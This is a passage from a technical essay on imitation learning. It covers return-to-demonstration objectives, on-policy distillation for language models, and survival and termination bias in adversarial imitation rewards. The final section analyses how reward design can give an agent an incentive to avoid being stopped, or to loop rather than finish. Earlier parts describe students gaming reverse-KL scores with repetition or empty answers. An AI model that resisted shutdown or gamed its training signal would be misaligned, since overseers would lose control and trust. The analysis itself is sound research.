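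Matching, like maximising, is a long-horizon objective over states. A car that spends too little time on the road has to return to it to reduce the mismatch, and the benefit of returning comes from many later steps. Unlike maximising, matching gives no incentive to visit demonstrated states more often than the demonstrator did. This makes no difference in the original toy example, because the demonstrator is always on the road.

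### What may be left after training

After training, there is no reward, only a network. For the toy car, a fully trained SQIL network could consist of four numbers, one for each action in each of the two positions. On the verge, the values would be 99 for "steer back" and 98.01 for "carry on", since a car that carries on can still steer back a step later. These numbers summarise a long future, but choosing the larger one requires no prediction or search. The car would still choose "steer back" if someone closed off the road.

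The Lunar Lander policy wasn't much more elaborate. It had two layers of 128 units and no built-in procedure for comparing possible futures. Such a network probably isn't an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because their definition requires search. Looser definitions accept implicit representations of reward, so the stored values could count as a weak sort of goal under those.

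A better test is to block the car's usual way back. Suppose a hedge with several gaps runs between the verge and the road, and the car has learned to return through the nearest gap. After training, someone closes that gap with a barrier. Reaching the road through the next gap would take 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, this detour is worth 82 and staying on the verge is worth 0, so an agent that plans for the return objective should take the detour. A car that only has the reflex "turn left at the hedge" would drive into the barrier.

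The experiment would need a few precautions:

- The engineers freeze the network and score its first attempts. With more practice, even a table of four numbers can learn a new route.
- The car can see the barrier and has driven along the verge before. Otherwise, a failure might only reflect missing information.
- Neither the demonstrations nor the practice runs include detours around closed gaps, which the car could simply repeat.
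- In some trials the barrier closes a gap the car doesn't need. A change of route there would suggest that the car is reacting to barriers rather than to its chances of getting back.
- In others, the next open gap leads to a lane the demonstrator never used. This separates a goal of returning to demonstrated states from a habit of driving through gaps.

Psychologists use similar tests on animals. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which frogs saw prey behind a row of sticks they couldn't pass through, and proposes a version for robots. The robot first learns to reach a target in the open. It is then placed behind a row of spikes, where it can see the target but can't drive straight to it.

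### Experiments that come close

Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GAIL. A simulated point had to reach a target in a small maze, and during training the route went around the left side of a wall. In the test, the wall had moved and the opening was on the right. The transferred GAIL policy followed its old path and ran into the wall.

This looks like a reflex, but it doesn't rule out a return goal, because the policy could not have adapted, whatever its goal, unless its input showed the wall's new position. The maze is also a problematic test for a return goal in particular, because the demonstrator had always gone round the left side and never visited the states on the right. An agent trying to reach the target should have gone right, but an agent trying to stay among demonstrated states might have kept to the left-hand path as far as the wall allowed. In the hedge experiment,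 by contrast, the detour ends in demonstrated states.

Fu and colleagues succeeded in the changed maze by transferring a learned reward instead of a policy. They made this reward depend only on the state, and a new policy trained with it consistently reached the target. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old path even after retraining. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward can be reliable under every change in what actions do only if it depends on the state alone. SQIL's reward depends on matching the demonstrator's action as well as the state, so its objective is not only to be in the right state.

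They also tested a change of body by training a four-legged simulated robot to run, then shrinking and disabling two of its legs. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8 and didn't move forward, while a policy retrained with the transferred reward scored 130.3. *OPIRL* (2021) reports similar failures for imitation policies moved to altered bodies and attributes them to the policies overfitting instead of learning the underlying goal. Losing the use of two legs is a harsh test, though, and an agent could fail it despite having a goal, just as a person who has just broken a leg may fail to get home despite wanting to.

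Some policies do better. *oIRL* (2020) trained agents to cross a row of lava through an opening in the middle, then moved the opening to the right without retraining them. The method that divided the task among four sub-policies got the highest average reward, but most methods did very poorly in a second maze. Here too, the agents were heading for a target rather than returning from a mistake.

*ProDapt* (2025) shows why a successful detour can also be misleading evidence of a long-horizon objective. Its robots imitated a human operator who steered round obstacles. When they met an arrangement of obstacles that wasn't in the training data, policies with a short memory followed the wall away from the goal, turned back, and repeated this endlessly. A policy that also remembered where it had hit obstacles got past. Both kinds of policy imitated the same human behaviour, so the difference in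 memory explains the result without any difference in goals. The successful robot may have been applying a copied skill, because the operator had demonstrated how to get round obstacles.

These experiments show that imitation policies often fail when a route or body changes, which is a reason not to assume that a policy that returns to demonstrated states has a flexible goal. But none of them displaced an imitation learner from its demonstrated states and blocked its usual way back while leaving another open.

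### Looking for a plan inside the network

Researchers can get stronger evidence by blocking a route and examining the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent learned from rewards, not demonstrations, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game.

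Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's plans from its internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan. The agent also formed plans in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, which it had not seen in training.

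They then edited the agent's plans directly. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and the start of the long route as its next direction. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of a similar size. When they edited the planned route of a box instead, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

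A network can learn to plan from rewards alone, so the lack of a built-in planner doesn't prove that an imitation learner has only reflexes. But the Sokoban network was far better suited to planning than the one in Lunar Lander. It had memory, ran its internal computation three times before each move, and trained on 250 million steps of a game where one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Getting a car back onto a road usually requires much less foresight, so training may never favour anything beyond a good reflex.

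The same procedure could work on a learner trained with SQIL or GAIL. Researchers would look for internal activity that predicts which gap in the hedge the car will use, then edit it to represent that gap as one the car will never enter. If the car then took another gap, a plan would be guiding its return. Researchers would still have to find out the plan's goal. If the car planned its way to the undemonstrated lane just as readily, its goal would be to reach something that looks like a road, rather than to return to the demonstrated one.

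## Do language models trained on their own outputs learn to return?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token of existing text, which is behaviour cloning with log loss. When such a model generates text, each prediction depends on its own earlier tokens, so one odd token can leave it continuing a text that no writer in the training data would have begun.

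A language model that can't delete what it has written can't return to an earlier state the way a car can drive back onto the road. After writing "7 × 8 = 54", the best it can do is write "no, 56" and continue. Whether that counts as returning depends on whether the demonstrator makes mistakes and corrects them, as some do. In the work discussed here, the demonstrator is usually another language model, called the teacher, and the learner is called the student. The teacher gives every token some probability, so drift is a matter of degree. The student has drifted when the teacher would have been very unlikely to write the text so far.

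### The teacher scores every token

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own outputs. The version described here comes from *On-Policy Distillation*, a post the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025.

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, how probable it would have found that token after the same preceding text.
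3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the token's reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely. The student then writes new answers.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the reward is −3.9. The average penalty at a given point in the text is the reverse KL divergence:

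$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\left[\ln \pi_S(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_T(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here π_S is the student and π_T is the teacher, and the average is over tokens drawn from the student. Forward KL swaps the two models, so its average is over tokens drawn from the teacher. Both divergences are zero only when each token has the same probability under both models.

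Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. As in DAgger, the score depends on what the teacher would do next in the student's situation, so a teacher that would continue the mistaken reasoning trains the student to continue it too.

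The company set the discount factor to zero, so a token gets no credit or blame for the tokens that follow. It describes a higher value as more correct mathematically but found that this didn't improve performance, and chose zero for simplicity. This test is a little like the SQIL experiment with γ = 0, except that the company measured overall performance, not recovery from mistakes. A discount factor of zero also lets engineers train on unfinished answers, because no reward depends on how an answer ends.

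On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The post reproduces figures from the Qwen3 developers, whose student model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same problems after 17,920 GPU-hours.

### What changes when later tokens count

An earlier method gives each token responsibility for what follows. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimise the reverse KL divergence between whole answers. In the resulting update, the credit for token *t* is

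$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi_T(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'})}{\pi_S(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'})}$$

where *y* is the answer and *T* its length. This adds up the token's own reward and all later ones, with no discounting.

Suppose the student has just written a wrong step. The teacher would write "Wait" 30% of the time at this point and carry on 70% of the time. With γ = 0, training pulls the student towards the same 30%. Now suppose that a student who carries on will match the teacher less well afterwards, and collects 2 more in later penalties than one who writes "Wait". The divergence between whole answers is then smallest when the student writes "Wait" with probability

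$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-2}} \approx 0.76$$

This is a return objective. The student would turn back far more often than its teacher, because turning back leads to text where the two agree. If the student could match the teacher perfectly everywhere, it would have no later penalties to avoid, and both versions would have the same solution.

This objective doesn't always lead the student somewhere good. Gu and colleagues found that the sum favours short answers, and that students trained on it produced empty ones. This happens because a student that matches the teacher imperfectly incurs a small average penalty on every token. At 0.05 per token, the penalty for a 200-token answer is 10. If the teacher would end its answer immediately one time in a thousand, the penalty for always writing nothing is only ln 1000, or about 6.9.

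Small students also learned to produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. After a phrase has been repeated many times, the teacher assigns a high probability to another repetition, so a student that keeps repeating it matches the teacher easily. This resembles the car that drove into a ditch, where the demonstrator was easy to copy. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. But the teacher's probabilities depend on the text the student has already written, so even degenerate text can have a low divergence.

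To prevent both problems, Gu and colleagues divided the sum of later rewards by the number of tokens it covers, and mixed some of the teacher's choices into the text the student generates during training. The final method keeps a return objective, because a token's credit still depends on the text that follows it, but it no longer rewards the student simply for stopping early.

### A backspace key

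Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, gave the language model a more literal way to return by adding a backspace action that removes the last token. They point out that after a sufficiently strange token, there may be no continuation that resembles the training data, so an objective that encourages the model to return can't help unless the model can undo its choice.

Their objective matches occupancy measures over partial texts. It minimises a divergence between the data and an even mixture of the data and the model's own writing. The mixture includes texts in which the model has strayed from the data, so this loss, unlike the cloning loss, has a term for partial texts that never appear in the data.

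The network's raw score for each token serves as that token's long-run value, so no discriminator is needed. Training penalises differences between this score and the discounted value of the text that results from choosing the token. SQIL uses a similar penalty to spread value outwards from demonstrated states. When the model has begun a sum with a wrong digit, deleting the digit restores a familiar text with a high value, so the backspace also gets a high score.

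Cundy and Ermon also gave the model examples of correction by inserting a wrong token followed by a backspace at a small fraction of positions in the training text. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 arithmetic questions, such as subtractions in base 7. Without any inserted mistakes, SequenceMatch did only slightly better than cloning, because the model never learned what the backspace did. With a few inserted mistakes, it clearly outperformed a cloned model trained on the same corrupted solutions. In four examples, the researchers started the answer with wrong digits, and each time the model deleted them and finished at or near the right answer.

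A second experiment, on ordinary web text, separates the effect of the objective from that of the key. Its score, MAUVE, measures how closely generated text resembles human text, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | MAUVE |
| --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 0.85 |
| Next-token prediction, with backspace | 0.84 |
| Next-token prediction, with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 |

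The backspace did not help a model that had only learned to imitate its use. The model that combined it with an objective that accounts for where a deletion leads had the best MAUVE score, but each figure has an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03, so the lead over the repetition penalty is doubtful. MAUVE also doesn't count recoveries, so the improvement may partly reflect fewer mistakes.

### Seventy-two mistakes in a household game

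*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery most directly. It uses ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household tasks, such as heating an egg, by typing commands. The game's built-in solver can find the shortest way to finish from any position, so it can be used to identify "pivotal mistakes", which are actions that make the shortest remaining solution longer or the task impossible.

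Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failures contained a pivotal mistake. The researchers replayed each of the 72 from its first such mistake. Without help, the model completed the task in 8% of replays. The rate rose to 59% when the solver replaced the mistaken action, and to 58% when the mistake stood but the solver chose the next two actions. So most of these mistakes were recoverable, but the model usually failed to recover from them on its own.

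He and colleagues then trained the model with ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the teacher was a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. Failures fell from 79% of tasks to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The training had almost eliminated the original mistakes, cutting their median probability from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the right action still had a probability below 1% at every one of those turns, so other actions had replaced the original mistakes.

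Their own method, PivotOPD, adds training at and after the mistakes. A larger teacher model reads each attempt, picks out turns where the student may have gone wrong, and suggests a better action for each. It also suggests an action for each of the next two turns, starting from the situation the mistake created. A frozen copy of the student receives each action as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The student then trains on that text without seeing the hint. It also gets an ordinary reward for completing the task.

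In the final test, He and colleagues had each trained model continue eight times from just after each of the 72 mistakes.

| Training | Replays that completed the task |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.3% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD without the recovery turns | 45.8% |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% |

The PivotOPD model recovered about nine times as often as the untrained model. In one replay, the model had picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the PivotOPD model set the tomato aside, fetched the egg and finished the task.

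The two bottom rows make the fairest comparison because both of those models also trained on the reward for completing tasks, unlike the one from ordinary distillation. Even without recovery turns, the rate was 45.8%, so training to avoid mistakes and rewards for success had already taught a good deal of recovery. The recovery turns improved success on whole tasks less, raising a smaller student's average only from 72.5% to 73.7%. PivotOPD also improved a model's score on fixing real software bugs by 3.2 points, but that experiment didn't use recovery turns, so it isn't evidence about recovery.

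"Recovery" in this experiment means finishing the task. A model could do that by a route the teacher would never have taken.

### Why rare recoveries get so little training

A student that trains only on its own choices can learn to recover only if it sometimes happens to do so. He and colleagues show this with a short formula. Let *p*(a) be the student's probability of action *a* and *w*(a) the reward or score for taking it. When the student samples the actions, the expected change in the network's raw score for *a* is proportional to

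$$p(a)\left(w(a) - \mathbb{E}_p[w]\right)$$

The update to a recovery action shrinks along with its probability, *p*(a), however good the action is. Rewarding the student for success doesn't solve this. If the student has a 1% chance of choosing the right action, eight attempts will include it at least once only about 8% of the time. If all eight fail, the usual method of comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average gives every action a score of zero.

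Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, work out the difference between the two KL divergences for a choice between two tokens. If the student chooses one of them with probability *p* and the teacher with probability *q*, the push on the student's preference is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left(\ln\tfrac{q}{1-q} - \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right) \;\text{ under reverse KL,} \qquad q-p \;\text{ under forward KL.}$$

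Suppose the teacher would recover half the time.

| Student's probability of recovering | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

This is why PivotOPD uses forward KL on the recovery turns. When He and colleagues used reverse KL there instead, the smaller student's success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.5%.

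Li and colleagues tested the mechanism with errors instead of recoveries. They trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, an error their students almost never made. After 42 training steps on the students' own writing, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points in four model families, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 percentage points. The researchers then enlarged the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, only at the decision to end the list or continue, and without changing the update's direction. Students in both model pairs they tried then learned the error.

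With five times as many steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs overcame this barrier and learned the error under reverse KL. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in about one sample in 900 learned it within the original 42 steps. If recoveries behave the same way, on-policy distillation should strengthen the ones a student occasionally attempts and teach entirely new ones very slowly.

### Does the student have to keep writing new text?

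DAgger relies on a demonstrator who knows what to do in the learner's states. A teacher model may not know, because it too is reading text unlike anything it would have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's predictions after student-written reasoning diverged more from its predictions after its own reasoning as the text grew longer. The paper's method lets the student make small errors until its text becomes too improbable under the teacher model. It then returns to the last safe step, and the teacher writes a correction from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake, followed by an explicit transition and the correction. Fine-tuning on such text improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

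Two papers from October 2026 question whether continual practice is worth the computation it takes. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each student write its answers once, before training, and reused them throughout. This method beat live on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and came within 2.6 percentage points for the other three. It was also up to 11.4 times as fast.

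The advantage of fixed answers over live distillation depended on how similar the student and teacher were at the start. Zhao and colleagues compared the 64 tokens to which each model gave the highest probability at every point in the student's answers. In one pair, these tokens overlapped by 62.5%, and the student averaged 57.4% on competition mathematics after training with fixed answers, compared with 44.9% after live distillation. In another pair, with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods reached 74.1%. They suggest that a student very unlike its teacher produces longer and stranger text as live training goes on, which makes the teacher's scores less useful.

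Their fixed answers still came from the student and included its mistakes. In the two pairs where they tried the teacher's answers instead, the results were worse. So their findings are evidence against refreshing the student's text, but not against training on it. In DAgger's terms, collecting the student's visited states once was often enough.

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against training a student on its own text. They combined the skills of several specialised teachers in one student. Developers of large models have used this technique in different forms. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 learned from their own writing, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 learned from text its teachers wrote. In experiments with four models, plain fine-tuning on the teachers' successful attempts was about as accurate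 as on-policy distillation, which needed 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours. This held even for multi-step tasks such as ALFWorld.

The learning rate alone changed the fine-tuned models' validation scores by up to 11.3 points. Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons, tuning the fine-tuning more carefully and using only successful teacher attempts, and on-policy distillation's advantage shrank in all four. In the main experiments, though, the teacher and student started from the same model, which probably limits how far the student strays.

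These results are compatible with He and colleagues' replays, because overall accuracy doesn't measure how a model behaves after a mistake. A student can score well just by making few mistakes. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested whether their models would recover when started from a mistake.

### Which of these methods reward returning?

| Method | What affects the training signal for a token | Return objective? |
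| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | That token | No |
| On-policy distillation with γ = 0, on live or fixed student text | That token | No |
| MiniLLM | That token and agreement with the teacher later on | Yes |
| SequenceMatch | That token and the discounted value of the text it produces | Yes |
| PivotOPD | The action the teacher named, and whether the attempt succeeded | No, but it rewards finishing the task |

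Ordinary on-policy distillation can still produce return behaviour. If the teacher would write "Wait, that's wrong" after a bad step, the student learns to write it there too. PivotOPD's reward for success takes distant outcomes into account, and it can favour going back for the egg. But it rewards finishing the task by any route and gives no extra reward for being in states the teacher would visit.

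Self-correction is therefore weak evidence of a drive to return. SequenceMatch's training text included backspaces, and Wang, Yan and colleagues wrote transitions into theirs. Both were demonstrations of correcting, which a model can copy like any other phrase. Self-correction can also be a form of drift. Zhao and colleagues cite several reports of student models that got stuck correcting themselves during on-policy distillation and reached the length limit without finishing an answer.

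A better experiment would train two students that differ only in their discount factor, start both from the same wrong steps, and count how often each returns to text to which the teacher assigns high probability. As in the hedge experiment, the researchers could then block the usual correcting phrases and see whether either student corrected itself in other ways.

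## Do imitation rewards make an agent avoid being stopped?

Some imitation rewards give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped, and others give it a reason to end the episode as soon as it can. In the best-known cases, both incentives come from the value that the training program assigns to the time after an episode ends, not from the demonstrations. That value is usually zero by default.

### What an ended episode is worth

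Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described the problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. A reinforcement-learning program stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to putting the agent in an absorbing state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. In adversarial imitation, the rewards before that point come from a formula applied to D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the demonstrator's. Some of these formulas never give a negative reward, and others never give a positive one.

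Suppose the toy car imitates so well that the discriminator does no better than chance, which means D is 0.5 at every step. These are the discounted totals at γ = 0.99.

| Reward formula | Possible values | Total if the car drives on for ever | Total once the ignition is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | Never negative | 69 | 0 |
| ln D | Never positive | −69 | 0 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | Either sign | 0 | 0 |

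The imitation is equally good in every row, but a car with the first reward loses 69 when someone turns off the ignition, while a car with the second gains 69. The incentive to keep running is survival bias. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the incentive to stop termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

Neither bias would matter if all episodes had the same length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step would then change every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking would stay the same. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* points out that the proof showing these rewards reduce the mismatch with the demonstrator assumes episodes of equal length. If episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for each extra step and a negative one penalizes it.

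### When going round in circles beats finishing

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A second agent goes from the middle back to the start once before finishing.

Half of each agent's moves go from start to middle, so D is 0.5 for that move. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's moves but only a quarter of the second agent's, so D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The demonstrator never moves back to the start, so D is 0 for that move. With the reward −log(1 − D), the three moves earn about 0.301, 0.477 and 0. The logarithms are base 10, as Kostrikov and colleagues use for this example. Natural logarithms would multiply every reward by about 2.3 without changing which route earns the most.

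| Route | Discounted total at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06 |

So the detour earns more than an exact copy of the demonstration. For the direct route to earn more, the final move would have to earn about 50 times as much as the move from start to middle, but it earns only 1.6 times as much. With these rewards, the direct route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

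As training goes on, the discriminator raises the reward for finishing, but too slowly to correct this. If the agent makes more loops, the move to the goal becomes a smaller share of its behaviour, so D for that move rises. But with *k* loops per episode, the reward for finishing is only log₁₀(k + 2), so it would take about 10¹⁵ loops for this reward to become large enough.

Jena and colleagues derive a more general threshold. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward *R* for the demonstrator's action in any state and 0 for any other action. An agent that is one step from the goal can finish and collect *R*. Or it can alternate for ever between a wrong action, which earns nothing, and a demonstrated action that brings it back to the same position. Looping is then worth

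$$R\left(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is at least *R* when γ² + γ ≥ 1, which means γ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The threshold doesn't depend on *R* or on the length of the demonstration. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing. The argument assumes that a demonstrated action can undo the wrong one, which isn't true of every task.

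Jena and colleagues also trained agents in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 demonstrations from a trained program. In the first two, the episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure if the agent opens the wrong one of four doors, opens a blue door before a red one, or touches lava. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
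| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ln D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, the agents almost never finished before the time limit. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push it. An arm trained with the positive reward on 600 human demonstrations completely failed to reproduce the behaviour.

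### Good scores for the wrong reason

The third row of the table shows that an agent can learn to cross an empty room without any demonstrations. When D is fixed at 0.5, every step brings the same penalty, and the agent heads for the goal because reaching it is the only way to end the episode and stop the penalties. The same reward fails when the agent has to open two doors in the right order, because opening the blue door straight away also ends the episode.

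Survival bias can also look like imitation. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper using the positive reward, with an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5. The agent reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behaviour cloning. It had learned nothing from the demonstrator, but hopping helped it avoid falling and so keep collecting reward.

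*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* trained more than 500,000 agents, and its results suggest that this bias is common. In five of the ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives when the program gave ended episodes a value of zero. This advantage disappeared once the program learned a reward for the end state. The paper concludes that without this correction, the bias largely drives learning.

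It also affects the evidence on recovery. Reddy and colleagues mainly compared SQIL with a corrected version of GAIL, but their appendix also includes the original. In Lunar Lander, the original used ln D, which encourages the learner to end the episode quickly, as landing does. From starting positions that appeared in no demonstration, the original succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 67% for the corrected version and 89% for SQIL. From the usual start, the two versions of GAIL were almost equal, at 95% and 93%. So an agent can get much better at recovering from an unfamiliar position because its reward encourages finishing quickly, without any stronger incentive to return to demonstrated states.

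The original GAIL used the positive reward in the video games Breakout and Space Invaders. The program treated each lost life as the end of an episode, so survival bias encouraged the agent to do what the games reward. This biased version beat SQIL in Breakout and roughly equalled it in Space Invaders, while the version corrected for the bias did worse than SQIL in both.

SQIL still gives the end state a reward of zero. With a small weight on the learner's own transitions, its rewards are close to those of Jena and colleagues' ideal discriminator, with *R* = 1, so in theory its learners should also loop through the same states. Yet Reddy and colleagues report good results both in tasks where ending the episode is always bad and in tasks where success requires ending it. They conclude that SQIL isn't sensitive to the reward at the end. Physics may have helped in Lunar Lander, since a falling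 spacecraft can't easily repeat part of its descent.

### Giving the end state its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator score the end of the episode too. After the last real step, the program adds a move into an absorbing state and another from that state to itself. An extra input to the discriminator marks the state as absorbing. The discriminator then learns from the demonstrations whether being in that state is typical of the demonstrator, and the agent keeps receiving the resulting reward indefinitely.

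This reverses the result in the three-state example. At γ = 0.99, the demonstrator spends about 98 of its 100 discounted steps in the goal state, and the agent that loops once spends about 96. D in that state is just over 0.5, so with natural logarithms each step there earns about 0.70. The direct route now earns 70.0 in total and the detour 69.0, so the agent gains by finishing early because the demonstrator did.

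An absorbing state has a constant reward *r*, so its value is *r*/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly made training much less stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues do use it, but with fixed rewards. With rewards of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, the absorbing state is worth 100 in the demonstrator's data and −100 in the learner's.

They tested this on a point that had to move to a green area without entering a red one. Entering the red area ended the episode, and the demonstrator never did so. A learner trained with IQ-Learn, an earlier method that assigns ended episodes a value of zero, did not reach the goal consistently, because the penalty for ending in the red area was too small. The learner with the corrected end value solved the task. *RAPID* (2025) applies Al-Hafez and colleagues' method, including its treatment of absorbing states, to drones that navigate at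 high speed using cameras.

Jena and colleagues object that a single end state makes all endings look alike. The table supports this. With four doors, the agent using the learned end reward chose the right door only 26% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Opening any door brings the agent to the same rewarded state, so only the last step before it can show that the door was wrong. They add that engineers can't always modify a simulator to include an absorbing state. However, their results come from their own version of the algorithm, which learned from fresh practice, while the original reused old experience. Marking each kind of ending separately might help if the simulator reveals which one occurred.

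### Are rewards of either sign neutral?

Another remedy is to leave the end state at zero and use ln D − ln(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Jena and colleagues call this reward neutral. In their idealised case, a demonstrated action earns *R* and any other action earns −*R*. An agent one step from the goal gets *R* for finishing. If it loops instead, it gets

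$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

This is always negative, so the agent should finish at any discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong action earns −*R*, which is also worse than following the demonstrator.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already argued that this reward isn't neutral early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. If D is 0.05, each step earns about −2.9, so the agent can reduce its total penalty by falling over and ending the episode. Their concern is whether an untrained agent will last long enough to learn to follow the demonstrator, whereas Jena and colleagues compare the total rewards available to an agent that already knows how.

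*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) provides evidence that the early stage matters. The table shows results for GAIL with five demonstrations, where a score of 1 roughly matches the demonstrator's performance.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| ln D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
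| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

In the first three tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, and the supposedly neutral reward fails as badly as the negative one. In HalfCheetah, where episodes almost always run for a fixed number of steps, the reward's sign makes no difference. This fits Kostrikov and colleagues' explanation, but the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm matters too. In another walking task, the neutral reward does poorly with one algorithm and very well with another.

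Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought, but these tasks are poorly suited to showing its harm because staying upright for longer is usually part of doing them well. Jena and colleagues' grid worlds are a fairer test because success ends the episode, and the positive reward failed in all of them. The remedies seem to work better together. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, the neutral reward combined with a learned end state did best in every task where the demonstrator was a trained program, but the positive reward did best with human demonstrators.

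### Choosing a bias on purpose

Engineers still choose the sign of the reward deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains a controller for humanoid robots with a constant positive reward at every step to discourage behaviour that ends the episode early, which is a sensible aim for a robot that shouldn't fall over.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improve a large pretrained robot policy with a learned reward. Like the starting reward of Xu, Chen and colleagues, it uses the logarithm of a cloned policy's action probabilities, but it subtracts the logarithm for a policy that gives every action the same probability. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for wrong actions in demonstrated states and zero in unfamiliar states, so it encourages the robot to return to where the demonstrator would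 be. The method succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks.

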